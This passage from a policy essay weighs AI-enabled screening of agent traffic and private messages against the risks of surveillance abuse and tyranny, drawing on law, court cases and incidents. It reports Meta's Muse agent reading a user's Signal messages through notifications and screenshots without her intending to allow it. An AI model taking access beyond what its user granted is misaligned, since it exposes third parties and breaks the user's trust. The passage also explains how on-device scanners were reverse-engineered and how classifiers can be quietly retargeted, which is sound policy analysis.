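| China's June standard | 3, if all agents adopted the codes | Not specified in public reports | Published, probably voluntary |
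| AI AGENT Act | 2 and part of 3, on large platforms only | The user, and the FTC in an investigation | Bill |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | 3, for visits to websites | The website | Bill |
| New York's crawler bill | 3, for visits to news sites | The news site | Passed, awaiting the governor |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 1 | The organisation | Bill |
| EU logging duty | 1, for high-risk uses | Developer, user organisation and regulators on request | Adopted, with a delay proposed |
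| EU disclosure duty | 2 and 3, for contact with people | The person the agent contacts | Binding |

None of them reaches scope 4, which covers messages between people.

If several agents split a dangerous DNA order among suppliers, the American platform rules would not apply, because a DNA supplier is unlikely to have 50 million customers. A university that followed the Stop Rogue AI Act's standards would have a good record of its own agent's order but could not see the others. The EU's logging duty would not cover purchasing agents. In China, a mandatory code could show each supplier which agent had placed its order, but someone would still have to compare the suppliers' records.

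### What a screening law would have to add

To build society-wide screening on one of these regimes, a government would have to make identification compulsory wherever agents could do serious harm, including for agents that use ordinary web pages. It would also have to require records that the principal could not delete. Someone would need the legal power to compare records from different organisations before a crime had occurred, and to stop an agent based on the results.

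China is closest to having such a base. Its guidelines already combine registration, traceability and interception, and a single regulation could make the identity codes compulsory. That regulation would still have to specify what each log contains, which agencies may search it, and how the codes are authenticated, so that dangerous agents can't use stolen ones.

Parts of the AI AGENT Act would be useful for an American screening system, especially the register of providers and the common technical standards for verifying agents. To use the bill as a basis for screening, Congress would have to remove the user's right to delete records, extend the bill beyond large platforms, and give an agency regular access to the records. That access would raise the constitutional questions about searches that de Mello Barreto discusses. These changes would reverse much of the bill's purpose, since it requires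 an agent to serve its user and protect the user's data.

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act is a weaker starting point because it creates no lasting record. The Stop Rogue AI Act would encourage organisations to keep comparable records, and a later law could require them to send a few high-risk entries, such as DNA orders, to a central body. The EU could do something similar by adding such purchases to its list of high-risk uses, but it would also have to specify which actions the logs must include and create a body to compare them. Under the existing rules, regulators request logs to check whether a system complies with the law, not to search for plots.

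None of these laws would make an agent's identity reliable across borders. An American platform would have little use for a Chinese identity code it could not verify, and a supplier in China might have as little use for an FTC registration. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible systems could split the internet of agents into separate networks, and argues that countries will need at least a basic agreement on logging, traceability and permissions. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, has set up an industry association for agent standards, which the Chinese technology companies Huawei and Lenovo have joined. Shared standards would let one country's investigators read another country's logs, but the investigators would still need a treaty or national law to give them access.

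## Extending screening to people's private messages

None of these laws covers messages between people, but a log of agents' traffic already contains many of them. Suppose the laboratory manager lets the purchasing agent read the work inbox to find suppliers' quotes. The inbox also holds a reference for a job applicant and an email in which a student, who has never used an agent, writes about an illness. If the agent opens either email while searching, the text goes into the model. The AI company's classifiers can then check it, and the university's gateway may store a copy.

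Agents can also reach messages that their users did not mean to share. In November 2026 Muse, an agent from Meta, reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. The employee said she had not given Muse access to other apps, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Tests by Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute reproduced this kind of access. Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that Muse read the text in notifications on Android phones, while on Macs it opened Signal and took screenshots. The tests did not reproduce the problem on an iPhone. Meta replied that Muse can enter other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant. Both accounts may be true, since people often accept permissions during set-up without working out what they allow.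 But even if the employee had granted access this way, her sister had not.

An operator could screen fewer private messages by logging only what agents do, such as payments and DNA orders, and not what they read. But the operator may need the emails an agent has read to tell a dangerous order from a routine one, so there will be pressure to log them too.

### Three ways to reach a private message

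If a government wanted to screen messages that never pass through an agent, it would have three main technical options.

The first method is access at the service. An email provider that holds readable copies of messages can scan them itself or give investigators access. This is the simplest method, but it fails when the service carries only end-to-end encrypted text. It also creates a valuable target for hackers. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) cites Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that got deep into US telephone networks by compromising the systems built for lawful wiretaps.

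A government could instead require weaker encryption. For example, a service might keep a spare key to every conversation, or add an investigator to a chat without telling the participants. Anyone who steals the key, or gains control of the function that adds investigators, can read the messages too.

Client-side scanning leaves the encryption alone and checks the message on the user's device before the app encrypts it. For known images, it works roughly like this:

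1. Child-protection organisations compile fingerprints of known abuse images. The company sends the list to every phone in a form that users cannot read.
2. A user attaches a photograph to a message, and the phone calculates its fingerprint. This is a perceptual hash, which, unlike the hashes in a tamper-evident log, stays nearly the same if somebody resizes or compresses the picture.
3. The phone, or the phone and a server together, compares the fingerprint with the list.
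4. If they match, the phone sends the company a report, perhaps only after several matches.
5. A reviewer looks at the image and, if the match is correct, the company informs a clearing house or the police.

Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021 for photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage. The system would have revealed nothing to Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple delayed it after an outcry and abandoned it in December 2022.

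### Objections to scanning on the device

The best-known critique of client-side scanning is *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), by 14 computer security researchers, several of whom helped to invent modern cryptography. They argue that it can fail, people can evade it, and governments and others can abuse it.

Abelson and colleagues object mainly to the scale of the scanning. A wiretap with a warrant targets a suspect, while a scanner on every phone examines everybody's data all the time. Supporters reply that the phone reveals nothing about people whose pictures do not match a list of abuse images, so nearly everyone keeps their privacy. Abelson and colleagues answer that scanning on the device is no protection in itself, because whoever controls the list controls what the phone reports. The list could be changed to target banned political pictures, and a software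 update could extend the scan from pictures to text.

Apple's answer was to accept only fingerprints that at least two child-protection organisations in different countries had supplied, so that no single government could add one. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 2022 that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations if its designers built in such protections. This argument has merit for a list of images, because independent experts can examine each one and agree that it shows abuse. But a government could still change by law who supplies the list.

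Putting the scanner on the user's device also lets offenders study it and look for ways around it, and lets attackers look for harmless pictures that trigger a match, perhaps to frame somebody. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted a version of its fingerprinting program and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second program on its servers would check each match. A second check helps against false matches, but not against offenders who avoid a match.

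Finally, a scanner is extra software with access to private data, which gives hackers another target. Supporters can fairly say the same of most apps, but users can delete an app they distrust, whereas a compulsory scanner would have to be designed so that users couldn't remove it.

### The EU's proposal to scan messages

The nearest precedent for screening everyone's messages is the EU's Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which the European Commission proposed on May 11, 2022, and which opponents call "chat control". It would require services to assess the risk that offenders might use them and to take measures such as age checks. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, if those measures were not enough, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a "detection order". The order would force the service to scan messages for abuse images for up to 24 months, or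 for grooming for up to 12 months.

Such orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services, so the original draft included client-side scanning, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Child-protection groups and several governments supported the proposal. Privacy groups, hundreds of scientists and Germany's data protection authorities opposed it. *Chat Control*, by the campaign site PeaceLink, reports that the legal service of the EU Council, where the member governments meet, concluded in 2023 that orders covering all of a service's users would amount to indiscriminate surveillance. That November the European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and allow searches only of particular suspects.

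The governments took longer to decide. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed dropping compulsory detection orders because of concerns about rights, security and the reliability of the technology. A month later, the Council adopted a negotiating position without a duty to scan. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) objected that it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

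A temporary 2021 exemption from EU privacy rules already allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily for abuse material. It expired on April 3, 2026, after Parliament refused to extend it unconditionally. Germany's chancellor and federal police complained that companies now had no legal basis for scanning. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reports that in July more members of Parliament voted against an extension than for it, but they fell short of the 360 votes needed to block it. The exemption therefore returned and will last until April 2028.

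Parliament did win one important change. The new exemption does not cover content to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be" applied, so in effect it also excludes messages that the phone has not yet encrypted. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* notes that this rules out client-side scanning, which the earlier version had allowed.

Negotiations on the permanent law continue. A sixth round in late September ended without agreement on private chats, as Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports. Ireland, which now chairs the Council, set out a compromise in a confidential paper of November 27 that soon leaked. The two sides' positions, as described by Rudl, Head Topics' *Chat scanning* and the partisan Austrian magazine Freilich in *Chatkontrolle*, are:

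| | Parliament's negotiators | Irish paper |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages | Those of particular users | Everyone's, if the company chooses to scan; particular users or parts of a service under compulsory orders |
| What to look for | Known abuse images | Known and new images; grooming under voluntary scanning, and perhaps later under orders |
| Who must approve | Normally a judge | Nobody for voluntary scanning |

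The Irish paper argues that Parliament's conditions would make companies less willing to scan and would make new images and continuing abuse harder to find. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a quick agreement. The next round of talks is due on December 8, 2026.

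More than four years of negotiation have not produced a requirement to scan encrypted messages, even for evidence of a crime that almost everyone condemns. Screening them for dangerous plans would probably meet at least as much resistance, unless a disaster changed public opinion.

### From known images to unknown plans

The EU dispute over what to detect fairly closely follows how hard each kind of material is to detect. Root.cz's *Chat Control* reports that Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovakia want to limit detection to known images, while France and Hungary want to include grooming as well. A program can match a known image by its fingerprint. With a new image, it has to judge what the picture shows and sometimes how old somebody is. To detect grooming, it has to interpret a conversation.

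A plan for a catastrophe would be even harder to detect, because there is no known copy to match it against. A program would have to infer the plan from free text. Novelists, students and people making jokes may use the same words as a plotter, who may also avoid suspicious words altogether.

The safeguards for lists of forbidden images do not transfer well to a classifier for dangerous plans. Two organisations can compare their image lists and keep only the images on both, but the classifier has rules, examples and millions of learned numbers, with no list of forbidden messages to compare. An auditor can only try messages on it and see which ones it flags, and might miss a secret change that made it flag the members of one political movement.

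A phone would also have difficulty recognising a plan divided among several people, because it has access only to its own user's conversations. To compare them with other people's, it would have to send some information about harmless messages to a central server, which would break the promise that phones reveal nothing without a match.

### Agents built into phones and computers

In 2026, operating systems began to include agents that read private messages for a different purpose, to help the user. Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini can examine what is on the screen to answer questions or carry out tasks. They can read messages there because the app has already decrypted them.

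On November 20 Signal announced that it would block AI agents from capturing messages by default. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), calls the new agents an existential threat to Signal because the company cannot control what happens to messages once an agent has captured them. On iPhones running the latest iOS, the app now prevents screenshots. On Android, it turns on a similar protection when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen.

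Whittaker acknowledges that the protection is incomplete. An agent might still find messages in the device's files, and Signal has no workable way to block agents on Macs. Users can also switch the protection off. It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* points out that one participant who does so may expose everyone else in the conversation.

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to keep agents out of an app, including its screen, files and notifications. It also wants proper documentation, because its staff have spent months investigating how these agents obtain data. Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane* reports that the three companies declined to comment to Politico, but Whittaker is cautiously optimistic about talks with Apple and Google. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents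 from reading messages* (2026) reports that Apple had begun to let iPhone users exclude chosen apps from Siri AI before Signal's announcement, and that another update, in the same week as the announcement, closed the route that Muse had used on Macs.

An assistant may capture many messages in a chat without either person noticing. The other person could always take screenshots, so a sceptic might say that little has changed, but people usually screenshot only a few messages and know that they are doing so. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* makes the sceptic's point about a similar product and treats privacy partly as a question of whom to trust.

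Udbhav Tiwari of Signal warned Politico that governments could demand that technology companies hand over the data an agent collects, and would then have no need to break encryption or install spyware, Antena 3 reports. How much they could obtain depends on the agent's design. A company would have little to hand over if the agent processed messages on the phone without uploading or storing them. A government could also order a company to have the agent look for particular content and report it, though no such order is publicly known. This would make the agent a client-side scanner, more capable than the one Apple designed in 2021 because it can interpret text and see every app.

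### Legal limits on screening everybody

Courts have decided several cases about governments that collect or search the communications of people they do not suspect of wrongdoing, but they have not ruled on society-wide screening of AI agents.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a warrant requires probable cause and a specific description of what the police will search. Screening all messages starts without a suspect, so it could hardly meet these conditions. The protection is weaker for information that people give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police needed no warrant to record the numbers a man dialled. It narrowed this principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history. A federal appeals court had decided in 2010 that the contents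 of stored email are protected. The government can therefore get metadata more easily than content, but it may need a warrant for metadata that reveal someone's life in detail.

Supporters of screening could rely on two exceptions. First, the Supreme Court allows a trained dog to sniff luggage for drugs without a warrant, partly because the sniff reveals only contraband. Matching known abuse images is somewhat similar, but a classifier for dangerous plans is not, because it would mostly flag lawful messages. Second, in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down roadblocks whose purpose was to find drugs, but added that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be legal. That might support an emergency search for a particular plot, though it gives much less support to permanent screening for plots that may not exist.

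The European Court of Human Rights came closest to addressing the encryption question in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to store the contents of all messages for up to six months and metadata for a year, and to help the security services decrypt messages. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram to help it read the encrypted chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order.

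The court found that Russia had violated the right to private life. It objected to the storage of everybody's messages, to the security services' direct access without adequate safeguards, and to a duty to decrypt that would affect all users, including those who threatened nobody. But in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises the operation at the start and others supervise and review it. Client-side scanning lies between the two cases. Supporters can argue that it requires no decryption, while opponents can argue that it affects every user, much as a duty to decrypt would.

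**The EU Court of Justice** has dealt mainly with metadata. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages, and in 2016 it held that member states could not require such "general and indiscriminate" retention to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it made an exception for states facing a serious and genuine threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable. They may order general retention for a limited period, subject to review by a court or independent body. The court is stricter about content. In 2015 it held that giving the authorities general access to the contents of communications violates the essence of the right to private life, and no public benefit can justify such a violation.

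### How the tests apply to agents and to people

An AI agent has no right to privacy, but its principal does, and so do the people whose messages it reads. The table gives the likely result for four kinds of screening that a government might make compulsory:

| What the government requires | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on a few risky actions by agents, such as DNA orders | Probably lawful, like bank reporting rules | Probably lawful with safeguards |
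| Metadata logs of all agents' traffic | Uncertain after *Carpenter* | Doubtful except during a serious national security threat |
| Screening of everything agents read and write | Probably unlawful without warrants | Probably unlawful |
| Screening of everyone's messages | Very probably unlawful | Very probably unlawful, especially if it weakens encryption |

The narrowest version is the safest because it examines transactions and little private conversation. The second row is harder to judge. A log of a supplier's agent contacting a warehouse's agent reveals almost nothing about anybody, but a log of someone's personal agent may show which doctor, lawyer and political party they contacted. In addition, the European cases concern telecoms companies, and courts might apply a different standard to an AI provider. In the third row, limiting the law to agents makes less difference than it seems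 to, because personal agents carry so much human conversation.

A company that screens its own agents (scope 1) has more freedom, because the Fourth Amendment limits the government and employees may have agreed to monitoring. Consent is less useful for screening outsiders' messages. US federal law generally lets one participant in a conversation consent to its interception, but some states require everyone's consent. EU communications privacy rules generally require consent from all the users concerned. The laboratory manager therefore could not simply consent on behalf of the student who emailed about an illness.

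The emergency exception in *La Quadrature du Net* offers the best legal argument in Europe for a wider screen. It also lets a state analyse everyone's traffic data automatically, and preventing a catastrophe is the sort of purpose the court meant. But the analysis must use specific and reliable criteria, and a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act on it. A screen that flagged 10 million harmless messages a day, as in the earlier example, would have difficulty meeting the first condition and would need about 210,000 reviewers to meet the second. The screening would also have to end when the threat did, unless the state had a new justification for it.

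## Abuse by governments and operators, and the safeguards proposed

Legal limits protect the public only while the operators of a screening system obey them and later governments leave them in place. A system that can find a terrorist plot among billions of messages can also find strikes, leaks to journalists and opposition meetings, perhaps more easily.

### How little would have to change

Whoever controls a classifier's written rules could replace "plans to release a pathogen" with "plans to hold an unauthorised demonstration", generate new training examples and retrain the classifier. The gateways, agent identifiers and logs would stay the same, and outsiders might not notice the change.

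The new screen would also be much more precise. In the earlier example, a screen for dangerous messages with 99 percent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent raised about a million false alarms for each real one. Suppose that 1 percent of messages criticise the government. With the same error rates, a screen for criticism would have a precision of 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.00099), or about 91 percent. The other 9 percent of flagged messages would be false alarms, which a government that wanted to frighten its critics might tolerate.

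Surveillance states used to have too few people to read what they collected. If each message took ten seconds to read, 10 billion messages a day would require about 3.5 million full-time readers. Assuming an AI model costs 10 cents per million tokens and the average message has 200 tokens, it could read them all for about $200,000 a day. American civil liberties groups already worry about this. A coalition letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* warns that AI makes it cheaper and easier for the government to analyse Americans' data at scale. The privacy group EPIC (2026) reports that the government wants to use AI on data it buys from brokers or collects through foreign-intelligence surveillance.

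Abuse can take three forms. In staff misuse, an employee breaks the rules for private reasons. In function creep, lawmakers or officials extend the system to new purposes, often openly and sometimes with good reasons. In a seizure, a government turns the system against its opponents and removes whoever might object. A safeguard against one form may not prevent the others.

### Officers who track people they know

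Number-plate cameras are a good guide to what staff do when they have easy access to sensitive records. Flock Safety, the largest US supplier, logs billions of plates a month, and police can search the records without a warrant.

Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee police officer, used Flock cameras to track a woman he was dating and her former partner. Prosecutors counted 179 searches in two months, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, and Ayala gave the reason each time as "investigation". One of the victims found the searches on a website that publishes Flock's search logs; the police's own checks had not caught him. Ayala resigned and received a year's probation. Mother Jones' *Police keep losing their jobs for using Flock cameras to stalk people* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since charged the officer who investigated him, Tehrangi Chapman,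 with misusing the technology in the same way.

*Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras* (Jacobs) cites a Washington Post review that found at least 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers, often to track women they knew. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents of several kinds, including wrongful stops. Flock says misuse is a small fraction of all searches. That is probably true, but nobody can calculate the fraction, because police departments usually read the logs only after a complaint. Reading them more often might not help much. Milwaukee police entered "investigation" as the reason for more than 1,000 searches in 2025, so an auditor could not have told which were proper.

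The reviewers of a message-screening system would have similar opportunities, and a former partner's messages reveal more than the route of her car.

### From stolen cars to an abortion

Police acquired license plate readers to find stolen cars and missing people. In May 2025 an official in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,345 Flock readers for a woman's car and entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female".

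The sheriff and Flock said that the woman's family feared for her safety. EFF, an American digital rights group, later obtained police records that describe a "death investigation" of a foetus. According to the lead detective's sworn statement, deputies asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman and learned that state law did not allow it. The Record reports that the investigation began two weeks after the abortion, so a medical emergency is an unlikely explanation. The sergeant who ran the search mentioned concern for the woman and her children in his report, but he wrote it almost a month later, after the case had become national news.

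The search covered cameras in Illinois and Washington, where the law protects access to abortion. When several states share a system, the most restrictive one can use all their data to enforce its laws. It could do the same with a shared log of AI agents' traffic, which might show who had asked about abortion pills and which pharmacy their agents had contacted.

Function creep is hard to resist because many of the new purposes are good. In May 2026 the FBI invited bids to give it access to license plate readers, according to Cybernews' *FBI wants Flock access, Claude's a snitch, and AI sets food prices*. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says such data have helped the bureau rescue kidnapped children. A society that had built a system to screen communications for catastrophic plots would face the same argument for using it against kidnapping, then fraud, then illegal immigration. Refusing would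 mean ignoring evidence it already had of a crime.

### Improper searches of foreign-intelligence data

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), enacted in 2008, allowed intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When an American wrote to one of these foreigners, the agencies collected that message too. FBI staff could search the collection for an American's name if specific facts suggested that they would find foreign intelligence.

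The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how often FBI staff failed to meet this condition. In 2020 and 2021 they improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. Some staff did not understand the rule, and others did not know they were searching Section 702 data, because the software included it unless they opted out. The cases therefore show how carelessness can expose political donors' private messages, but they are weak evidence of a political plot.

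Reforms helped reduce improper searches. The FBI changed the software so that staff had to opt in, and a 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American and the Justice Department to audit it afterwards. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that 98.6 percent of these searches then complied with the rules. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9 percent. The inspector general found that the widespread improper searches seemed to have stopped, but thought one year of data was too little to show that the problem was over.

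The percentages cover only the searches the FBI counted. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a policy institute that wants tighter limits, explains that the FBI also had a "filtering" tool that let staff search for Americans without recording a reason, getting approval or leaving anything to audit. The Justice Department learned of the tool in August 2024 and switched it off in early 2025. In March 2026 the court that oversees the programme raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

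Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the ruling was still secret on September 24, almost two weeks after the legal deadline for declassifying it. Its exact findings are therefore uncertain. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Patel has told Congress that more than 99 percent of the FBI's searches comply.

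It is even harder to establish whether anyone now uses the data for political purposes. Recorded FBI searches for Americans rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in a year, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026). Searches concerning politicians, journalists or religious leaders more than tripled in 2025, according to a Senate speech published by GovInfo. The speaker suspected political targeting but acknowledged that senators did not know whom the FBI had searched for. The increase might also reflect real foreign attempts to influence such people.

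### Filtering for political control in China

A government that controls the rules for message filtering can use it to suppress criticism and information, as has happened in China. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent test messages through WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app. *Censored Contagion* (2020) identified 516 combinations of words about the coronavirus that WeChat blocked in group chats during the first six weeks of 2020. Some criticised the government, others were neutral, and several referred to Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues about the virus. A second Citizen Lab study that year found that WeChat also analysed files that users outside China sent to one another, and used the results to censor users inside the country.

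*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports a study of millions of social media posts, which the researchers downloaded before censors could remove them and later checked to see which had disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials often survived. Censors concentrated on posts that might bring people together to act, even when the posts supported the government. Screening for catastrophic plots also involves looking for coordination.

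These 2011 data cover public posts, and China has tightened its rules since then. China's leaders also wanted political control from the start, so the case is good evidence of what a captured screen could do but little evidence of how likely a democracy is to lose control of one.

### Chilling effects

People may also censor themselves because they think somebody is watching, even if nobody abuses the system. Several studies of this chilling effect compare behavior before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed the extent of its internet surveillance.

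Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used 32 months of data to compare monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method, and the trend changed from rising to falling. But public interest in terrorism also depends on the news. A conflict in Gaza, for example, distorted the figures for the article on Hamas. Penney also had no data on individual readers.

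Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google search data from several countries. They asked people to rate search terms by how likely each was to get the user into trouble with the US government. After the Snowden revelations, searches for the riskier terms fell by a few percent. Some users may have switched to a more private search engine and kept reading the same material.

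An experiment can rule out the influence of the news. In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder made some participants, depending on their attitudes to surveillance, less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular. But Stoycheff measured what participants said they would do, not what they did.

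These studies make it likely that surveillance discourages some lawful reading and speech, but they give little idea of how much permanent AI screening would do so. People might get used to it, as they have to cameras in shops, or they might become more cautious because a machine would read every message. An average can also hide the most important losses, because the one person in 10,000 who stops writing to journalists may be the one with evidence of a crime by the government.

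### A tyranny that nobody could end

Critics of universal surveillance fear that a dictatorship that had it might never fall. Past dictatorships ended partly because opponents organised in secret, officials changed sides, or people could see that life was better elsewhere. Caplan (2008), an economist, argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* that new technology and a world government could remove these weaknesses. He guesses that there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He has no data to calculate this figure from, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

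Bostrom, whose argument about dangerous inventions is the main case for universal surveillance, acknowledges that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. His definition of an existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so an unending tyranny could count as one. He calls a system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it. If the chance that an abusive government takes power is 1 percent a year, for example, the chance that one does so within 50 years is 39 percent.

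Bostrom replies that this risk must be weighed against the risk of catastrophe without surveillance. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even make tyranny less likely, if it replaced a worse one that a government would otherwise build during a crisis. Governments do act quickly after attacks. President Bush signed the Patriot Act in October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks, and it greatly expanded US surveillance powers, according to WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state*. But a frightened government could also expand a system that its careful predecessors had built, which would be easier than building a new one.

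In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that tyranny could itself increase the number of people who want a catastrophe. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers under China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is not evidence that the effect is real, and by Bostrom's method the effect would have to be large to matter much. Even a tenfold increase in the 8,000 willing people of the earlier example would raise the risk by only about a quarter.

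### What would have to be known to weigh the risks

A simple model shows which facts matter. Suppose a society already uses narrower measures, such as checks on DNA orders. Let *p* be the remaining chance of a catastrophic attack this century, *r* the share of that chance that wider screening would remove, *t* the amount by which screening would raise the chance of lasting tyranny, and *k* how many times worse the tyranny would be than the attack. Ignoring all other costs and benefits, wider screening is worthwhile if

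*pr* > *kt*.

If *p* is 1 percent and *r* is 40 percent, screening lowers the chance of an attack by 0.4 percentage points. If tyranny and the attack would be equally bad, screening is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 0.4 points. If the world would recover from the attack but never from the tyranny, *k* might be 10 or more, and the limit falls to 0.04 points or less.

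Nobody can estimate *t* that precisely. Historians can study how democracies have collapsed, but no past government had a machine that could read every message. An estimate would require evidence on whether surveillance makes a collapse more likely, how much longer it keeps a dictatorship in power, and whether a later government could dismantle the system. Estimating *r* requires knowing how many plotters would move to private AI models. The effectiveness of the narrower measures also matters, since every attack they prevent reduces *p*.

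The calculation favours small systems. A rule requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders could hardly help a dictator, so *t* is close to zero and even a modest reduction in the chance of an attack justifies the rule. The uncertainty about *t* matters most for scope 4, which covers everyone's private messages.

### What each safeguard would stop

Supporters of screening propose safeguards to keep *t* small. The table shows how far each one would work against the three kinds of abuse.

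| Safeguard | Staff misuse | Function creep | Seizure by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow published rules | Makes violations easier to prove | Forces a public change of the rules | Does not stop it |
| Warrants | Stop most casual searches | Stop searches outside the law, but not a change in the law | Work only while judges are independent |
| Split decryption keys | Stop a lone employee | Work if keyholders refuse new uses | Work only if the government cannot control enough keyholders |
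| Short retention | Limits what staff can find | Limits searches of old messages | Protects past messages only |
| Independent audit | Deters and detects | Detects unannounced uses | Fails once the government controls the auditors |
| Expiry dates | Do not stop it | Force a new debate | Do not stop it |
| Confidential checking by AI | Stops staff from browsing | Works only if someone else approves each question | Does not stop it |

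None of the seven reliably stops a seizure. The best protection against that is a system too limited to be worth seizing.

### Rules, warrants, audits and expiry dates

A narrow rule names what the screen may look for, such as orders for listed DNA sequences, while a rule against "threats to public order" would cover almost anything. An operator can publish the rule but keep the classifier's details secret, so that plotters don't learn exactly what it detects. However, officials can interpret even a published rule in secret. For example, US law defined what counts as a search of Section 702 data, but agencies used filtering tools that they did not treat as searches.

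A warrant requirement could make reviewers get a judge's permission before opening a flagged message or learning who sent it. The warrant would not authorise the automatic scan, which starts without a suspect. Judges also take time, and agents can act within minutes, as the DeepMind experiment showed. A system could briefly hold suspicious actions automatically and require a warrant for anything more intrusive.

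Audits have worked fairly well when there were records to check. The inspector general credits oversight with bringing the FBI's improper searches to light. Searches would be harder to hide if the software opened a message only after recording the search in a tamper-evident log held by an outside body. AI could then check every search, not only those that someone complains about. Flock has introduced a tool that looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one vehicle, but police departments do not have to use it.

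Auditors also need staff and independence. The FBI's internal audit office has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its employees learned that the office would lose its separate status and its senior post.

These controls can also make a system less useful. FBI searches had been falling for several years before the recent increase, and some officials told the inspector general that staff might be avoiding searches they should run. A reviewer who needs three approvals to open a message may not seek them, and could therefore miss an important message.

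An expiry date ends a power unless lawmakers renew it. For example, Congress did not renew Section 702 in time, so it lapsed on June 12, 2026. But under the law's transition rules, orders that a court had already approved stay in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that these orders can last up to a year, after which the government will generally need an individual court order for each target. The current orders run until March 2027.

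The lapse gave reformers a chance to bargain for a warrant requirement. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the administration and some Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, when stricter limits are more likely. Donald Trump wrote "KILL FISA" in 2024 but, as president, asked for an 18-month extension in March 2026. An expiry date is therefore weakest as a safeguard when the people who decide on renewal also use the power. It would be stronger if collection stopped on that date and the operator had to delete the data it held.

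### Split keys and short retention

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a system works only if several independent parties agree, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Cryptography can enforce part of this by splitting the key that decrypts stored messages.

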